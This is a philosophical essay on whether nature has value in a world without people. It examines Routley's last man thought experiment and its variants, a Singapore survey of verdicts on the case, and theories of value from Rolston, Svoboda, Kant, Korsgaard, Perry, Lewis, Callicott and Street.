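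Routley himself considered a different principle in 1973, that people must avoid acts that *would* harm others if others were placed in the environment. The last man would then be wrong to ruin a forest that a visitor could have enjoyed, even though no visitor will come. Routley found this "none too adequate". Lamb thinks it only extends human chauvinism to merely possible humans, and that it might protect much less than a theory on which nature has final value. For example, it would not protect moss that no imaginable visitor would care about or benefit from.

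Other versions of the story change it so as to exclude particular explanations:

| Version | What changes | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The last people | A large final generation clears the wild for what it considers good reasons | The act is wrong because it is wanton |
| The last redwood | One person fells a tree when only plants, microbes and invertebrates will remain | The act is wrong because it kills birds, mammals and other vertebrates |
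| The virus | A laboratory accident kills all plants as well as all people and animals | The loss is bad because of somebody's motives |
| The modal last man | No other person is even possible | The trees are valuable because some other possible person values them |

In the Routleys' own extension of the last man example, the last people know that radiation has made them infertile. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and turn the remaining forests into pastures or plantations. They may believe that this is the way to salvation, or they may be meeting reasonable needs or keeping everyone employed so that nobody broods on extinction. Routley still says that they have behaved badly. Lamb notes that this version raises a new question, whether the final value of the wild outweighs the real, if temporary, usefulness of destroying it. But that usefulness also makes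 the verdict easier to resist. If the last people need the land to eat, I suspect that many readers who condemned the last man would let them use it. Those readers could still think the forest valuable but judge that the need for food outweighs its value.

*The Last Man* (2010), a blog post on applied ethics, gives the redwood version, in which the last human being fells the tree just for fun. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) describes the virus case, which comes from the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren. In its account, a virus that wiped out all human and animal life would be bad, but Warren thought it would be worse if the virus wiped out the plants too. The two outcomes differ only in whether plants survive when nobody is left to see them, so the case is similar to Moore's comparison but uses living things.

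### What else could explain the verdict

Perhaps we condemn the last man because of what he is like. Martin Peterson and Per Sandin defend this view in *The last man argument revisited* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Sylvan* (2019), they argue that our responses to the example vary with the man's motives, and that his character and motives explain any supposed wrongness better than values in nature do. This fits the original story fairly well, because a man who spends his last days killing things for no reason has an unattractive character, and Routley said little about why he does it. The encyclopedia leaves open whether the explanation also covers the last people, who act for the best of reasons.

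A defender of this explanation also has to specify which motives are bad. If the last man spent his final week smashing icicles, we might think him odd, but hardly wicked. The defender can reply that people who enjoy destroying living things tend to be dangerous to others, whereas people who enjoy smashing icicles don't, and that we apply to the last man a reaction learned in ordinary life. This is plausible, but the last man has no one to endanger, so anyone who accepts this account of her reaction should find that the reaction weakens on reflection. If it doesn't, she probably thinks something in the forest was worth sparing.

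The virus case is a better test because a virus has no motives, so someone who thinks the bare Earth is worse than the green one can't be judging anybody's character. But someone who feels strongly about the last man and not at all about the virus has learned that she was reacting to his character.

Harm to animals is harder to exclude. Routley stipulated that the killing is painless, which rules out suffering but not loss. A healthy elk that dies painlessly still misses years of grazing and company, and many people think this is bad for the elk. They can condemn the last man for that reason without supposing that trees matter at all. The Routleys saw this difficulty and wrote that their wilderness example would need a variant without sentient individuals to count against people who extend ethics only as far as animals. The redwood example mostly meets that requirement, although some invertebrates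 may be sentient. People's judgments about the redwood are therefore the best evidence of what they think about plants, and many people are much less certain of their verdict in that case than when elk are included.

A preference utilitarian, who wants as many preferences as possible satisfied, has another explanation. As the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot pointed out, a person can want stands of mountain ash to remain a century from now, and that desire can be satisfied or frustrated after she dies. If most people who ever lived wanted life on Earth to continue, the last man frustrates all those preferences. Routley objected that this makes the wrongness depend on what people happen to want. Whether the blue whale survives, he wrote, "should not have to depend on" what people know or see on television. We can test the explanation by imagining that everyone in history shared the last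 man's tastes. If wiping out all other life still seems wrong, past preferences aren't the reason.

Finally, the reader may have brought in an observer without noticing. She may picture the devastated landscape as if she were standing in it, and recoil from what she sees. That would be a mistake she should try to correct for, because nobody sees the landscape. Or she may simply judge the empty world by the values she holds now. She can't avoid doing that, and there is nothing wrong with it. People judge the distant past in the same way without imagining that they were there.

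We judge the last man's act from the present, and this does limit what the example can show. Elliot described a form of subjectivism, the view that value comes from the attitudes of subjects, on which a thing can have value when no valuers exist, as long as somebody values it at some time. A reader of the story values the forest now, so the forest that the last man destroys has value, and this subjectivist can condemn him too. As Lamb argues, the example does refute a stricter subjectivism, on which a thing has value only while somebody values it. On that view, a last man who spares the forest acts no better than one who destroys it, because once he is dead nothing is better or worse than anything else.

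So the last man case can count against bearer anthropocentrism, at least for readers who keep their verdict after considering the redwood and virus cases. It can't count against source anthropocentrism, because O'Neill's emotivist, who approves of rain forests existing after humanity has gone, agrees with every verdict that Routley wanted.

### Removing every possible person

The logician Zach Weber tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the example. Routley had held that a thing can be valuable in a world without valuers as long as there is a valuer in some possible world, which fits the Routleys' proposal about ideal valuers. Weber thought this undermined the point of the story, that the trees matter quite apart from people. In a blog post, *The Modal Last Man* (2011), he therefore imagined the last *possible* person. You are the only person left in this world, every other possible world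 is empty of people, and you spend your time killing the trees. Weber thought that anyone who condemns the original last man should condemn this one too, even though no other valuer is possible who could give the trees their worth.

Lamb answered in the comments that requiring a possible valuer means only that somebody could recognise the value and give a defensible theory of it. He argued that anyone who drops this requirement is saying that the trees have a value nobody could ever recognise, which simply asserts objectivism. Lamb agreed that the modal last man acts wrongly, but said he could think so because he was an actual man who valued those trees. Weber replied that he supposed he was "insisting on a blunt objectivism".

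Neither of them mentioned that if every other possible world is empty of people, there is no possible world in which this man spares the trees. On the usual understanding of "could", he couldn't have spared them, and it is strange to call an act wrong when the agent could not have done otherwise. This gives us some reason to doubt that his act was wrong, whether or not the trees have value.

*Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man* (Weber 2017) presents this problem as a dilemma for the last man thought experiment. If the last man is close to human concerns, he is a man like us doing something we find repellent, and our reaction may reflect those concerns rather than any value the trees have on their own. Weber calls this the Local problem. If the scenario cuts every connection with human beings, words such as "good" and "wrong" no longer have a clear sense, which is the Global problem. The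 scenario would have to be close enough to human concerns for these words to mean something and far enough away to show that value is independent of us, and no possible scenario seems to be both.

Weber's solution is to use an impossible scenario. His "ultramodal" last man draws on Routley's work in metaphysics and non-classical logic, and the blog post had already described him as the only person in any world, possible *or not*. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a scenario with contradictory requirements would support every verdict equally. Routley helped to develop paraconsistent logics, which block that inference and let people reason about an inconsistent situation without concluding that everything is true in it. Weber argues that an impossible scenario can meet demands that can't all be met in any possible world.

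Logicians can reason about impossible worlds, so that part of the proposal is respectable, but a logic doesn't supply the reliable intuition that the modal last man case lacked. Hardly anyone has a considered reaction to a person who is alone among all the worlds, including the impossible ones. An opponent can also reply that if value independent of all valuers appears only in an impossible world, this more or less agrees with his own view.

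The dilemma is less troubling for someone who only wants to know whether a forest can have final value. It doesn't matter to her whether that value ultimately comes from human attitudes, so she can rely on examples close to human concerns. Only a defender of detached value needs examples as remote as a world with no one in it.

### A survey in Singapore

All these arguments begin with a verdict about the last man. Don Mannison, an Australian philosopher who called himself a human chauvinist, asked in 1975 what anyone could say to a person who didn't share it. He added that a survey, of the kind somebody has since carried out, would not help, because the Routleys had to show that one response was right, not that people tended to give it.

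Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*, gave 1,508 residents of Singapore a version of the story. A market research company recruited them online in October and November 2020, with quotas to match the national population by age, gender, race, income and region. In the story, a world war kills all but one human being and leaves other living things unharmed. The survivor dies soon after activating a device that, as planned, destroys all life on Earth 1,000 months (about 83 years) later.

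Participants were randomly assigned to read a version in which humans before the war had depended on nature as they do today (741 people) or one in which they no longer did (767 people). They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the last human had acted wrongly. The researchers used this rating as their measure of a sense of moral duty towards future nature.

The researchers wanted to test an idea popular in conservation policy, that nature matters because of people's special relationships with it, such as dependence or belonging. If this "relational value" explained the verdict, people should have judged the act more harshly when humans had depended on nature. But the average rating was 5.372 in the dependent version and 5.392 in the independent one, and the researchers found no evidence that dependence raised the rating.

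Before reading the story, participants had also rated twelve statements about value, two for each of six combinations. Half concerned "intrinsic" value, for example that sentient organisms are valuable in themselves, independent of anything else. The other half concerned relational value, for example that nature forms part of one's sense of identity. Lan and colleagues used each pair of ratings separately to predict the wrongness ratings:

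| Statements about | Kind of value | Coefficient (95% interval) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient beings | Intrinsic | 1.071 (0.973 to 1.170) | 4381 |
| Non-sentient beings | Intrinsic | 0.965 (0.872 to 1.060) | 4441 |
| Ecosystems | Intrinsic | 0.918 (0.825 to 1.011) | 4486 |
| Ecosystems | Relational | 0.546 (0.464 to 0.628) | 4719 |
| Non-sentient beings | Relational | 0.417 (0.341 to 0.493) | 4774 |
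| Sentient beings | Relational | 0.416 (0.338 to 0.494) | 4782 |

The AIC measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and a lower score is better. Belief in the intrinsic value of sentient beings was the best predictor. If the regression was logistic, as is usual, one extra point on the scale for this belief multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by about 2.9, compared with 1.7 for the best relational scale.

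The gap between intrinsic and relational value is large, but the gaps among the three intrinsic scales are small. The statements about plants and other non-sentient organisms predicted the verdict nearly as well as those about sentient beings. Because each model contained only one scale, the study can't show what either adds to the other. The result does not support the idea that people condemn the last human only for the animals' sake.

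I am more cautious about the intrinsic scales for two reasons. People rated the value statements first, and someone who has just agreed that we should consider protecting organisms whether or not this benefits humans may want to answer later questions consistently. The scales also don't separate sources of value from bearers. An emotivist who loves forests could agree that we should consider protecting them regardless of human benefit.

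The answers to a control question deserve more attention than the main finding. The researchers asked whether humans are fully dependent on nature in real life, to allow for people who couldn't put the real world out of their minds. Agreement strongly predicted a harsh verdict (coefficient 0.826), and once the researchers included it, the average relational score no longer made a clear difference. Perhaps people who care about nature in general agree with both statements. But some participants may have condemned the destruction because nature keeps humans alive, even though the story had no humans left in it. If so, they smuggled a human beneficiary, if not an observer, into the story.

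The survey answers part of Mannison's challenge. The verdict isn't peculiar to environmental philosophers, since a broad sample of one city's population gave ratings well above the midpoint of 4. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that other communities, particularly indigenous ones, might answer differently. But the story left open whether the killing was painless, gave the last human no motive, and had animals killed along with everything else, so the ratings can't distinguish between the rival explanations. A better survey could do so by replacing the vandal with the virus, using a planet with only plants on it, and asking which outcome is better as well as who acted wrongly. Even then, Mannison would be right that agreement on a view doesn't make it true, since a universal preference for the green planet is what O'Neill's emotivist expects and what Moore once expected too.

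### Rolston's case for value without valuers

Rolston relies more on biology than on imagined worlds. He begins with a view he associates with Callicott, that human beings confer final value on a tree when they take an interest in it for its own sake. He objects that their interest adds nothing to the tree, which has the same age, size and strength as before, and that the supposed value has occurred in the person. Such value comes to the tree from outside, so Rolston thinks "extrinsic" would be a better name for it.

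He then turns from humans to other living things. A free-tailed bat leaves her cave in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour by sonar, and returns to find and nurse her own pup. She values the insects and the pup, so Rolston thinks it absurd to say that there were no valuers before people. A plant feels nothing, but it repairs its wounds, makes toxins against grazers and resists death. Rolston says that its genes distinguish what is from what ought to be, because they direct it towards one state and away from others. He concedes that things don't matter *to* a plant, but says that they matter *for* it. If sunshine benefits a tree, he finds it hardly coherent to ask whether it is also valuable to the tree.

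He moves from organisms to species, which maintain a form of life while individuals come and go, and then to ecosystems, which have raised the number of species on Earth from zero to five million or more. He uses "systemic value" for the value of a process that produces valuable things. He says it would be foolish to value golden eggs and disvalue the goose that lays them. He concludes that there can be value without valuers, as there can be law without a lawgiver and biology without biologists. If one insists that value needs a valuer, then anything "value-able", in the sense of able to produce value, can count as one.

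Rolston is convincing about the bat, who wants things whether or not human beings exist. He is also right that things can go well or badly for a tree when no one is watching. But that shows only that something can be good *for* the tree, and the question about an empty world is whether it is good *that* the tree flourishes. Westeren's coronavirus also maintains itself, and things can go well for it too. Robin Attfield, whom Rolston quotes, made the same point more gently when he said that trees may have a good of their own without having value of their own.

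The argument from production is weaker. We value a goose as more than a source of eggs, but its capacity to suffer is reason enough for that. A machine that made golden eggs would be a better comparison, and few people would value it for anything but the eggs. "Biology without biologists" is also ambiguous, because "biology" can mean living things, which existed before anyone studied them, or the study of living things, which did not. The two sides disagree about whether value is like the living things or like the study. If "valuer" can mean anything that produces value, the axiom that value needs a valuer no longer excludes anything Rolston's opponents wanted to exclude.

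None of this shows that a living planet without minds would be worthless. Rolston has shown that such a planet would contain much that we could describe as success and failure. But he needs a further premise, from outside biology, to conclude that the success is good.

### Two worlds that look exactly alike

Svoboda (2011), in *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans*, argues that nobody could have evidence for that premise. His argument is about detached value, which he calls mind-independent intrinsic value.

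Imagine two natural worlds, A and B, that are alike in every respect except that some nonhuman things in A have detached value and nothing nonhuman in B does. An investigator named Hubert explores both as thoroughly as he likes. He finds the same trees, the same rivers and the same bats. If he infers from what he sees in A that its trees have detached value, then he must infer the same in B, where it is false. Svoboda thinks that we are in Hubert's position, since we can't tell which kind of world we live in. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

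1. If we are justified in believing that nonhuman things have detached value, we have evidence for it.
2. The evidence must come from a faculty of intuition or by inference from observable properties.
3. It can't come from intuition, because humans have no faculty that perceives such properties directly.
4. It can't come by inference, because the same observable properties could exist in a world without detached value.
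5. So we have no evidence, and the belief isn't justified.

The obvious reply, which goes back to Moore, is that B is impossible. Moore thought that a thing's natural properties determine how good it is, so two things alike in all natural respects must be equally good. Svoboda answers that his argument requires only that B be logically possible, and that the description of B contains no contradiction.

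He is right that there is no contradiction, but this isn't enough for step 4. Evidence for a claim doesn't have to make the claim's falsehood inconceivable, and we would have hardly any evidence if it did. Fossils are evidence of dinosaurs, even though there is no contradiction in a world that looks exactly like ours and began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. A scream is also evidence of pain, even though we can conceive without contradiction of a world where other people scream and flinch but feel nothing.

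Svoboda has a better argument, which uses Gilbert Harman's example of someone who sees children set fire to a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. We have reason to believe in dinosaurs because they explain fossils, and in the cat's pain because it explains the scream. But according to Harman, the observer's upbringing and psychology completely explain her judgement, without any extra property of wrongness. The same seems true of a visitor who finds a forest valuable. Detached value would explain nothing about the forest or about her, so neither gives her a reason to believe in it.

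This objection is serious but not decisive. A defender of detached value can reply that it was never meant as a hypothesis to explain observations. We believe that pain is bad because we have reflected on pain, not because its badness causes anything. Such reflection isn't an inference from observable properties, and it needn't be a special sense that perceives invisible ones, so step 2 may leave out the method that moral philosophers normally use. But the defense then depends entirely on reflection, and reflection on empty worlds led Moore to one answer in 1903 and another in 1942.

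Svoboda's argument also applies to human beings, although his title mentions only nonhumans. Take two worlds with the same people, who have the same bodies, thoughts and friendships, and suppose that people have detached value in only one of them. Hubert could interview everyone and still not know which world he was in. Harman's point holds for people too, because psychology explains why some of us think that forests matter, and it explains at least as well why we think that people do. Svoboda writes in his introduction that we have no good reason to believe that "anything" has such value.

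So a human chauvinist can't use this objection to deny detached value to trees while keeping it for people. Ross, who believed in objective goodness but only where there are minds, would have to give up his objectivism or find a flaw in the argument. Any flaw he found might also weaken the case against the forest's value.

One could try to exempt humans on the ground that we know our own case from inside. Somebody with a migraine doesn't seem to *infer* that it is bad. If that counts as evidence of value, Hubert has some, at least about himself. But the evidence concerns feeling rather than humanity, and he has as much reason to extend it to a burning cat as to a stranger. It also isn't clear that the badness is detached, since a migraine that nobody minded might not be bad. The evidence fits James's one-creature universe very well but has no bearing on the redwood.

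## Theories on which valuers give things their value

In James's one-creature universe, a lizard could make a warm rock good by enjoying it. Several philosophers have built theories on the idea that valuers give things their value, and critics sometimes call all such theories human-centred. The label fits only theories that require the valuers to be human. What a theory implies about a world without humans also depends on whether valuers can give value to things in a world they don't live in.

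### Kant and the purpose of creation

In section 86 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant writes that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere desert that existed for nothing. This is probably the best-known claim that a world without people would be worthless.

The argument starts a few pages earlier, in section 82, in the book's *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*. Kant asks what living things exist *for*. Plants seem to exist for the animals that eat them, those animals for the carnivores, and all of them for human beings, who alone on earth can form the idea of an end and arrange other things into a system of ends. But he admits that one can also reverse the order, as the botanist Linnaeus did. On this view, carnivores exist to keep down the plant-eaters, and humans exist to keep the whole in balance by hunting, which makes humans a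 means too. Humans are also subject to nature's destructive powers. Kant concludes that nothing in nature, considered merely as part of nature, can be a final end, one that exists for the sake of nothing further.

So people can't give creation a point just by being clever animals. In section 86 Kant argues that their good will gives it one. This is a value that a person can give only to herself, by acting freely on moral principles. He rules out contemplation, because looking at a pointless world doesn't give it a point, and happiness, because the fact that a creature is happy doesn't explain why it should exist.

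Humans matter in this argument only because they are capable of morality. In the sentence about the desert, Kant adds in brackets that he means rational beings in general. He was willing to believe that other rational beings exist, and wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that he would bet everything he had on at least one of the visible planets being inhabited. Creation would still have its final end if humans died out and morally capable Martians survived, but without any such beings the island forest and its birds would exist for nothing.

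The argument for that verdict is weak, because a world could lack an overall purpose and still contain good things, just as an afternoon can be pleasant without serving any purpose. Kant himself thought that people have to judge organisms in terms of purposes because of how the human mind works, not because science has discovered purposes in nature. Haig (2023), in *Symbolic Art of the Highest Artist*, takes him to hold that we are "subjectively certain" that our moral vocation is nature's final purpose. Anyone who doesn't think of nature in terms of purposes doesn't need to say what the forest is for.

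Kant, by contrast, had argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, and that this principle is objective because all rational beings do so on the same rational ground. Callicott objects that this adds more self-valuers without producing any objective value. Once I realise that others value themselves as I value myself, I may treat their value *as if* it were an objective property, but it still comes from valuers. He also asks why a being that values itself should have to recognise that others do the same in order to matter. Infants and many people with dementia can't recognise this.

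### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard has spent decades on a version of the *Groundwork* argument that accepts that value comes from valuers. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the version she first published in 1986 and replies to its critics. Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello. With that example filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rational being doesn't pursue an end unless she takes it to be good.
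2. Learning the cello is just something she happens to want, and the objects of our wants aren't valuable merely as such.
3. So something further must explain why she takes it to be good.
4. The explanation is that she credits herself with the power to make her ends good by choosing them rationally.
5. That power is therefore the condition of the value of all her ends, and it depends on no further condition.
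6. So she must regard the power itself, which Kant calls her humanity, as unconditionally valuable.
7. Other people have the same power, so she must value their humanity too.

It is doubtful that Kant argued this way. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, reads the relevant passage as a survey of candidates for an objective end rather than a regress, and denies that Kant thought people special because they confer value on what they choose. Section 86 seems to support him, because absolute value there comes from a good will rather than from choosing ends in general. The argument could still be sound even if Kant never made it.

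Readers have had the most trouble with the move from step 5 to step 6. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes Korsgaard's original claim that, to play this role, rational nature "must itself be something of unconditional value". But a source doesn't have to possess what it gives. A registrar can marry couples without being married. Even if rational choice makes cello-playing good, it doesn't follow that rational choice is itself good.

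Korsgaard now says that she doesn't need the general principle. In her view, valuing a person normally means treating what that person cares about as worth having. If you help a friend move a piano, you show that you value your friend, not pianos. People also treat their own concerns as worth pursuing, just because the concerns are theirs. So they already value themselves, even if they have never thought about it.

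This is an improvement, but it relies heavily on "for no further reason". The phrase suits the cello fairly well. It doesn't suit Pister, who cared about the pupfish because he thought it worth saving, rather than the reverse. Korsgaard could reply that he was still trusting his own judgement that the fish mattered. But one can trust a judgement without regarding the judge as an end in herself, as people trust a thermometer without caring what happens to it.

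Even if the reply works, it shows that people value themselves, which may not seem enough to show that they *have* value. Korsgaard sees no gap here, because she explains value in terms of valuing and not the reverse. She now reads the argument as showing that valuing anything else presupposes valuing ourselves. On this reading, the argument does not prove that people would matter even if they all despised themselves.

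Step 7 needs separate support, since an egoist can say that he values his own ends because they are *his*, and other people's ends aren't. *Valuing humanity*, a discussion of a later version of the argument, notes that Korsgaard recognises the need for an addition here. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public, so my reasons can't have force for me alone. Many philosophers accept that I can *understand* your reasons but don't accept that I must therefore share them.

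### How the argument reaches animals

If people value rational choice in themselves, animals seem not to be ends in themselves, as Kant concluded. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that this conclusion confuses two senses of being an end in itself. In one sense, a being is an end in itself as a lawmaker who can help decide which moral principles everyone should follow, which only rational beings can do. In the other sense, a being is an end in itself if what is good for it is worth pursuing for that being's sake.

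When someone with a toothache looks for relief, she assumes that the pain matters and that others have some reason to help. She wants relief because she is a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because she wants to protect her rational powers. She wants food, warmth and company for the same reason. So she treats the good of such a creature as important. Things can also go well or badly for a dog, and if she denied that the dog's toothache matters, she would have to explain how her own is different.

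Rational beings still have a special role, because only they can make and follow moral principles. In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard holds that human beings are the only moral animals, meaning that only they can act in ways that are morally good *or* bad. She doesn't think this makes them nobler than other animals, and it isn't obvious that it would, since it includes the capacity for evil.

Kahn (2023) objects that we may value our animal nature only as the animal nature of *rational* beings. On this view, the woman cares about her toothache because it is the toothache of someone who reasons, and the dog doesn't reason. We can test this by imagining that a disease will destroy our reason next year and that a painful infection will follow. Most people would still fear the infection and want it treated, which suggests that they don't value freedom from pain only in beings who reason. Kahn could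 reply that they still think of the patient as the person who used to reason, so the test isn't conclusive.

Her treatment of "good for" implies that a world of animals without humans would contain much that is good, while a lifeless world would contain nothing good. Humans, unlike other animals, can claim that a finch's good deserves respect, and they can make that claim now on behalf of finches that will outlive them.

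### Perry's targets

Ralph Barton Perry, an American philosopher and a student of James, proposed a much simpler theory in his *General Theory of Value* (1926). A thing acquires value when somebody takes an interest in it, much as a thing becomes a target when somebody aims at it. By "interest" Perry meant any attitude for or against something, such as liking, wanting, hoping or fearing. Pister had an interest in his fish in this wide sense, which does not require personal advantage.

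The definition covers any interest, whoever has it. Perry's illustrations sound more human-centred than his theory. He says, for example, that the silence of the desert has no value until some wanderer finds it lonely and terrifying, but by his definition a lizard that liked the quiet would also give it value. David Prall, another interest theorist of the period, required only "some sort of a subject". Rolston quotes him next to Norton's much narrower claim that only humans are valuing agents. Interest theory doesn't supply an argument for Norton's claim, so it would need a separate one.

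In a world without humans, then, nests and seeds have value because birds want them, while a patch of moss that no animal cares about has none. But people can take an interest in things far away or long after their deaths, so someone today can hope that the moss will survive humanity. Perry's analogy doesn't settle whether value outlasts whoever took the interest. If an archer dies while her arrow is in the air, one can say that the straw disc is still her target or that it has stopped being one, and the choice seems to matter little.

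A more serious problem is that, on Perry's theory, no interest can be mistaken. If a torturer enjoys his victim's pain, the pain has value to that extent. Perry accepted this but ranked values by the intensity of an interest, by preference, and by how many interests a thing satisfies. The victim's interest in being left alone would normally outweigh the torturer's, but only because of what people happen to be interested in. If enough spectators enjoyed the torture intensely enough, their interests might outweigh the victim's.

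### Lewis and the meaning of "we"

Dispositional theories leave more room for error. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value as anything of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't is not valuing smoking. Conditions are ideal when the valuer has imagined the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Someone who thinks well of war because he has only seen parades can therefore be wrong about it, since he might feel differently if he fully imagined a battlefield.

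Lewis called his theory of value "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase Nolan (2021) highlights in *What Would Lewis Do?*. The theory is subjectivist because it makes value depend on valuers' attitudes, even though their present attitudes can be mistaken.

The definition doesn't mention human beings, but it does mention "us". If "we" means everyone, there may be no answer, because people might still disagree after perfect reflection. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for such theories. But even if all human beings agreed, one would still have to decide whether "we" always refers to people as they actually are or to whatever people there are in the situation under discussion:

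- **Fixed:** something is good in a situation if *we, as we actually are now*, would value it under ideal conditions.
- **Varying:** something is good in a situation if *the people in that situation* would value it under ideal conditions.

Suppose that in a thousand years everyone has come to approve of cruelty. Crowds gather to watch people suffer, and even the victims think this is how things should be. Suppose also that they aren't ignorant. They have imagined the victims' pain as vividly as anyone can, and they still approve and want to go on approving. (If fuller imagination would change their minds, they are mistaken on either reading.)

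On the varying reading, cruelty is good in that future. One could therefore improve a cruel world either by stopping the cruelty or by making everyone like it. Adding a drug to the water supply that made people love cruelty would not make the future worse by its own standards, as long as they still loved it when they fully imagined it. But most people would say that the drug makes things worse *because* it makes people love cruelty.

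On the fixed reading, cruelty is still bad in the future because we don't value it, or at least would not under ideal conditions. Changing future people's attitudes would not change its value, just as renaming a dangerous animal would not make it safe.

But the people of the future can use the same device. When they call cruelty good, they can fix the standard to their own dispositions and say that we failed to appreciate its goodness. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that two such communities aren't disagreeing. Each uses "good" for what its own attitudes pick out, so neither can properly accuse the other of a mistake. Lewis also thought that fixing "we" hides the worry more than it removes it. His theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, he wrote, "but it comes too close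 for comfort".

The two readings diverge even more over a world without humans. On the fixed reading, the island forest is still good after the last human dies if we would value its existence on imagining it fully. On the varying reading, what is good depends on the people in the situation. If only humans count as "we", nothing in a world without them is good or bad, including the suffering of an elk with a broken leg.

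Someone who wants to keep the varying reading could ask what people *would* value if they were present. Rolston discusses an approach of this kind, on which fossil trilobites were potentially valuable for hundreds of millions of years and became actually valuable when humans took an interest in them. But a person's presence can remove part of what makes something good. If a wilderness is good partly because nobody has set foot in it, as Muir's remark about "marks of man's work" suggests, then a visitor would be judging a wilderness that had just lost that feature. The fixed reading avoids this problem because its judges evaluate the wilderness without being in it.

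Another option is to let "we" include animals. This works better for Perry than for Lewis, because few if any animals want to want things. Lewis's account requires valuers to be able to reflect on their desires, but not to be human, so a Martian with that ability would qualify and a finch probably wouldn't.

### Value from humans, but not about them

Callicott agrees with these philosophers that value comes from valuing. He says that "value" is primarily a verb, and that the noun derives from it. He takes valuing to be an intentional act, which in philosophy means a mental act directed at something. People can value something without noticing that they do, like Callicott's philanderer, who discovers only when his wife leaves him that he loves her. On this account, a thing has final value when someone values it for its own sake.

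This view is usually described as making value anthropogenic (generated by humans) but not anthropocentric (centred on them). It allows Callicott to include things that theories based on self-valuing leave out. A plant or a bat can plausibly count as valuing its own life, but a species or an ocean can't value itself. People can value all of these for what they are. Since conservation is mostly about species and ecosystems rather than individual "bugs, shrubs, and grubs", Callicott thinks this is a decisive advantage.

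The value that humans generate can also limit what they may do. Callicott takes up an argument by the philosopher Warwick Fox about which side in a dispute has to justify itself. As long as a forest counts only as a resource, a logging company can cut it down without explanation, and objectors have to show that it would be more useful standing. If people recognised its final value in law, the company would have to give good reasons for felling it. That requirement would hold even if the forest's value came entirely from human attitudes, just as a promise binds the person who made it.

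Callicott's theory is weakest in explaining the value of things before anyone values them. He says that valuers don't value arbitrarily and that they give each other reasons. He compares environmentalists with Abraham Lincoln and the abolitionists, who gave other Americans reasons to value enslaved people as ends. But enslaved people already valued themselves, whereas the pupfish presumably didn't value its species. On Callicott's theory, the species therefore had no final value until somebody like Pister valued it. Yet if Pister had good reasons, they were facts about the fish that were true before he was born. It is natural to say that the species was *worth* valuing all along. If so, something about its value came before any act of valuing.

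Callicott could say that the species was worth valuing because people were disposed to value it once they understood it. That would make his theory similar to Lewis's, and he would then have to choose a reading of "we". If he refuses, it is hard to see what makes Pister's reasons better than those of someone who values a parking meter for its own sake.

He concedes that vertebrates value things too, so on his view animals can keep some value in existence without us. But nothing would have value in a universe that never contained a subject, unless subjects outside it could value it.

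### Street's Darwinian dilemma

None of this shows that value *must* come from valuers. Street argues that it must, based on the origins of human values. She is arguing against realists, who hold that at least some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. Anyone who believes in detached value is a realist in this sense.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People almost everywhere think that their survival is worth something, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. A creature that lived by the opposite judgements, for example that someone's kindness to you is a reason to harm them, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to treat a favour as calling for a favour in return. The influence is indirect, because people inherit unreflective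 tendencies rather than beliefs about reciprocity. Selection shaped those tendencies, which in turn shaped the judgements people make on reflection.

The realist has to say how this history relates to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

*There is no relation.* In that case natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course. It might get there, but only by luck. Most of our judgements about value would probably be false, and we would have no reason to trust even the judgement that pain is bad.

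*Selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth.* Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, judgements about value helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. Parents who thought they should feed their children fed them, and so had more surviving children. This explanation works whether or not they really should have fed them. The adaptive link account doesn't need independent truths, and it explains more clearly why the judgements were useful. It also explains more. For instance, people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and a realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth.

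One reply is that people can reason their way out of evolved prejudices. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she argues that we can assess a value judgement only by relying on other value judgements, and if selection distorted most of them, we would be checking bad judgements against other bad ones. Her argument is persuasive if selection distorted nearly all of them. If some are sound, we could use those to correct the others, but the two sides dispute whether any are.

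Realists have also defended the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Realists can make tracking plausible by identifying facts about value with natural facts that evolution could easily have equipped us to notice, such as facts about what helps people to cooperate. Street replies that this only postpones the difficulty, because the realist will use the same evolved judgements to decide which natural facts to identify with the good.

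Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that evolution gives us no new reason to doubt realism, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution has led us to roughly correct views about value without tracking the truth about it, because it made us like things that please us and call them good. If they aren't, we are badly mistaken about value, and the realist should accept that. Street could object that the realist isn't entitled to assume that pleasure is good. But we can't show that our eyes are reliable without assuming some facts about the world that we learned by using them, so it isn't clear why such an assumption is forbidden only in ethics.

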